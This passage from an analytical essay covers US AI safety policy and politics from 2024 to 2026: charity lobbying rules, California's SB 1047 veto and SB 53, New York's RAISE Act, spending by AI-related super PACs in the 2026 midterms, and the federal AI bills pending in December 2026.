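| Supporting or opposing candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, but not as its main activity | Its main activity |
| Tax deduction for donors | Yes | No | No |
| Must publish donors' names | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

The law says that lobbying must not be a "substantial" part of a charity's work, which is vague, so many charities choose a fixed limit instead. They may spend on lobbying 20% of their first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million. For a charity that spends $10 million a year, the limit in millions of dollars is

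$$0.20(0.5)+0.15(0.5)+0.10(0.5)+0.05(8.5)=0.65$$

It may therefore spend up to $650,000 on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact lawmakers. These limits are less restrictive than they sound, because a study that sets out the facts fully and fairly does not usually count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. Nor does advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing.

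A charity that wants to lobby more can work with a sister organisation. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, does research as a charity, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is its lobbying arm, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. Public First Action, an advocacy group for AI safety, has three linked super PACs, including one for Democrats and one for Republicans. On the industry's side, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future sent $10 million each to a Democratic and a Republican affiliate in the second quarter of 2026.

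This division of work makes the money harder to trace. If an advocacy group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC has to name the group but not the people who funded it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls election spending from undisclosed sources "dark money". Anthropic announced its gift to Public First Action, but the law would have let the company stay anonymous.

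### The bill California's governor vetoed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill and often helps to write it. Wiener's office later said that some of "the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted the bill, but that statement doesn't establish who wrote what. The sponsors' role is much better documented than RAND's role in Biden's order, because California's legislature names sponsors in its public analyses.

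One of these analyses, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), describes the bill as it stood in June. It covered models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training, and be able to shut down the model and every copy they controlled
- test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage
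- keep the model out of use if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable
- report safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028 pass an outside audit

A company could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labour, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

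The bill used the same operations threshold as Biden's order, but it also set a minimum cost, which would have kept smaller firms exempt even when cheaper computing let them reach that threshold.

The Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. Opposition grew over the summer. The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed the bill. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, told KQED that start-ups would be hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund replied that people could support the bill without finding stories of murderous machines plausible.

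Some opponents attacked the sponsors instead of the text. The Action Fund's parent charity received money from Open Philanthropy, and Fortune (2024) quoted the head of Y Combinator dismissing a list of supporters as "EA just doing EA things" (EA stands for effective altruism). Dan Hendrycks, the charity's director, had co-founded a company that tests AI models and might have gained customers from compulsory audits. He gave up his shares after critics pointed this out.

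The committee called the requirements "not onerous" because they largely matched procedures that companies already claimed to follow. This was fair for companies that keep their models on their own servers. Developers who publish their models for anyone to download had a stronger objection, because the bill asked them to guard against unsafe changes that other people might make later. The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, called some requirements technically infeasible in a statement that Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* reproduces. The coalition had a point, because developers had to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and two years later researchers still lack settled methods for judging whether a developer has done so.

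Wiener narrowed the bill in August. The last changes addressed many of the industry's concerns, according to Fortune (2024). He removed a planned regulatory division and the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred or become imminent. Anthropic had asked for changes like these and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI remained opposed and said the federal government should regulate AI instead.

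Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law about only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since small specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting, and that no "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI supported it. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener's office replied that Newsom was saying the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that he should have raised these points while the legislature could still change it.

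### What the later laws kept

Newsom asked a group of experts, led by academics at Stanford and Berkeley and the head of the Carnegie Endowment, for the analysis he had found missing. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, based on their advice. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a newer advocacy group, sponsored it. The Senate had passed it by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

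The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes that the bill's backers made to satisfy opponents. The backers dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Industry groups campaigned against it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that one of them had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year. Governor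 Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December with amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, according to *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026).

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, as signed | RAISE, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
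| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | From 2028 | No | No |
| Reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois restored the audit requirement when its governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Large developers there will need an independent audit every year from 2028. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states' laws look intentionally coordinated, because they share definitions and core duties and each adds something to the others. Dunne may be right, but the laws could also be similar because lawyers copy definitions that already work and companies lobby for states to use the same ones. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes how New York's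 law converged on California's. That convergence suited both legislators who wanted a law and companies that wanted only one set of rules.

California offers fairly strong evidence of influence by outside groups, because the record shows when each step happened. The sponsors proposed a bill, the governor asked experts for a report, the experts delivered it, and a bill based on it became law. At least two of the three original sponsors stayed with the effort throughout. The role of outside groups in New York and Illinois seems to be less well documented.

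Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 does not explain well why he later signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only the largest models, defines them by the same number of operations, and ignores the setting in which people use them. It differs mainly in requiring companies to describe their precautions, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to prevent catastrophes and held them responsible if they failed. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies" commitments that companies had already made voluntarily. Jones and her colleagues had seen the same pattern in proposals for commissioners for future generations, where politicians accepted the ones that gave nobody much power.

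### Subpoenas and the charge of capture

In October 2025 Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure, and Encode had filed a brief that supported part of his case. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. It also demanded Encode's private messages about SB 53, which had little obvious connection to the lawsuit. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas, including FLI.

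Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are normal in litigation, that Encode had chosen to join the case, and that the public deserved to know who was paying such groups. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said Encode had received nothing from Musk. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Kwon's question about funding was legitimate, and FLI did have an old connection to Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. But a company with hundreds of lawyers could have asked only about funding, without requesting everything a small non-profit had said about a bill. Even if OpenAI did not intend to frighten anybody, other groups will have noticed that a small organization has to spend time and money on lawyers to respond to a subpoena.

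The same month, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because the bill exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties.

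Sacks's claim about responsibility doesn't fit SB 1047. Three non-profits sponsored that bill, and Anthropic asked for it to be weakened before giving it lukewarm support. It also isn't clear how SB 53 would help Anthropic against its competitors, since Google, Meta and OpenAI all have the resources to publish a safety framework and most start-ups are exempt. A more modest version of the charge is harder to answer. If legislators write a company's existing practices into law, the company has helped set the standard while having to change almost nothing. Researchers who study corporate influence call this agenda-setting, and Anthropic's support for SB 53 is a good example.

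The charge then spread from the company to the non-profits. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. This is loosely true of much of the field, because Anthropic's early investors include major donors to AI safety, such as Dustin Moskovitz, but it doesn't mean that the groups do what Anthropic wants.

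The day before Crozier's article appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FLI, Encode and others wrote to the Senate's leaders that America's AI labs "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They called the labs' voluntary commitments insufficient and wanted the government to set binding standards. Signatories such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause are much older than Anthropic, and a front for the company would probably have been less critical of it. But Anthropic also favours some binding rules, so the letter is better evidence that the groups speak for themselves than that their proposals would hurt their donors.

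### Money raised and money spent in 2026

Leading the Future set out to elect candidates who favoured light regulation and a single federal law in place of state ones. Its largest backers were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who also gave $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, and Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers and teachers' unions, raised $11.7 million.

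These sums are donations to political organisations, not the organisations' spending on candidates. Transformer counts spending from filings with the Federal Election Commission, the government's campaign finance regulator (*About This Tracker*). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) uses that count up to 6 November.

| Side | Raised or received | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|
| Industry: Leading the Future and allies | More than $140 million by April | $27.9 million |
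| Safety groups and their allies | At least $51.7 million | $44.4 million |

The $140 million is Leading the Future's own figure, reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the total for the safety side and its allies includes only the Anthropic and Guardrails sums. The industry's side raised far more, but the safety side and its allies spent about 60% more on races. In the spring, the industry had been ahead in spending by $8.15 million to $3.56 million, according to a count by Transformer.

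Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million of the industry's money unspent, and Brockman had cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff. The spending column counts only independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that openly support or oppose a candidate, so it leaves out staff costs and other kinds of advertising. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traced some of this other spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the findings, including that more than $30 million passed through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

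*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts the safety side's total at $48 million. This figure includes gifts from individual donors, such as researchers at AI companies, so it measures something different from Transformer's $44.4 million, and adding the two would count some money twice.

### Did the money decide anything?

Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the most expensive contest, the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for and against him. According to WYSU (2026), an early advertisement against Bores said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". He lost in June, but said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI.

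In November the industry's side lost all three competitive general election races that Leading the Future had entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" in a statement quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Wiener, one of the Democrats Public First had supported, won a seat in Congress.

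Win rates are a poor guide to what such money achieves, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the cryptocurrency industry's largest super PAC claimed success in 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

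The safety side's record has a different problem, because anyone could have predicted most of the results from party alone. Gage lists nine of the Public First network's general election candidates, and party matches the result for eight of them. All four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, on a night when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and its ally Tomorrow Together, a group led by Democratic campaign veterans. Gage credits them with defeating all 11 of their targets, but that count includes Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. The ten candidates were nine Republicans and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles. A swing towards Democrats can't explain Gomez's defeat, but one race is not enough to show that the groups' money caused it.

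The results are also hard to read as a vote on AI safety. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but they may have been thinking about electricity bills and land. Many of the advertisements avoided the subject too. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs with names such as Jobs and Democracy ran advertisements that never mentioned AI, so viewers could not have known that an AI group was behind them.

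To measure the effect of the spending, researchers would need to compare similar races with and without it. This is hard to do for 2026 because the groups chose races for reasons that also affect who wins. Researchers can randomise smaller things, such as how a group asks for a meeting. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. The people who would attend were constituents who had also donated to political campaigns. The group described them as donors in a random selection of the requests, and in the rest called them constituents without mentioning donations.

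When offices knew that the visitors were donors, 12.5% arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff. When they did not know, 2.4% did. These percentages correspond to 8 offices out of 64 and 3 out of 127, so the result depends on 11 meetings. The 95% margin of error on the difference, in percentage points, is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.125\times0.875}{64}+\frac{0.024\times0.976}{127}}\approx 0.085$$

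or 8.5 points either way, which puts the true effect somewhere between about 2 and 19 points. When the researchers counted meetings with somewhat less senior staff as well, offices still gave donors access more than three times as often.

The experiment is good evidence that money helps donors get meetings, even when they have not threatened to stop giving. But Kalla and Broockman did not test whether the meetings changed any votes, or whether a large super PAC has more effect than a few local donors. It is reasonable to expect a super PAC to have more effect, because one that opposes a politician can also unseat them. That expectation largely explains why both sides raised so much.

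### Should research bodies go near elections?

The main argument for spending is that if politicians expect a rich opponent to attack them whenever they propose a rule, many will say nothing, and research papers won't change that. A fund on the other side makes it riskier to stay silent. The argument holds even if the money wins few races, as long as candidates know it is there. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor and donor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gave because he did not want AI companies to repeat what the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024, when its money influenced the positions of most candidates.

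The 2026 results give it some support. Leading the Future spent less than its opponents had feared, and several backers of regulation won. But Bores lost despite the safety side's spending, and staff protests at OpenAI and public anger about data centres had also made industry money less attractive. It is hard to say how much of the industry's retreat was due to the safety side's spending.

The main harm is to the reputation of research. A charity that has never spent money on an election may share a donor, a name or former colleagues with a group that has, and voters and hostile senators won't study the legal difference between them. Senior Trump allies were already attacking Anthropic and effective altruists in September 2026. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should step in "boldly".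 This may be good advice for Democrats, but an evaluator who has to persuade a Republican administration that a model is dangerous would not want to be associated with it. Some Democrats also disliked the strategy, warning that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI.

Public First tried to avoid taking sides by supporting both parties, but it ended up with Democratic winners and very few Republican ones. Leading the Future, which had its own reasons for recommending patience, correctly pointed out that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. A cause that depends on one party will struggle to get them.

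Lobbying seems worthwhile, since SB 53 would probably not exist without sponsors who persisted after a veto. Involvement in elections is harder for a research institute to justify. Unions, consumer groups and individual donors can counter the industry's election spending, and they don't need anyone to trust their tests of AI models. Institutes that want governments to rely on their evidence would do better to leave elections to these groups and to publish which of their own donors also fund campaigns.

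### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, another supporter, credited the improvements to "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in a statement from Obernolte's office, and welcomed uniform national standards instead of fifty different ones.

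By early December Trahan had revised the bill, Obernolte was no longer formally on it, and there were two stronger proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
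|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Lori Trahan, Democrat |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rule for release | Models must meet government standards | The government must approve each advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

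The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This goes well beyond the state laws and is closer to what opponents of SB 1047 had feared. The act would let the government limit how fast a company's AI gains new abilities, which in effect could stop a company from fully automating its AI research.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September had asked for this, along with compulsory independent audits and binding standards, though FRONTIER does not meet the demand for binding standards. The match is some evidence that the groups had influence, but that summer's AI incidents and an election that Democrats won also helped their cause a great deal. Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, has a clearer origin. Representative George Whitesides's office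 presents it as a direct response to the July statement by employees of AI companies, which more than 1,300 people had signed by then. The bill would have a government centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors, a small part of the international effort that the employees had wanted.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its backers will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law that month, most of its measures would not take effect until mid-2028.
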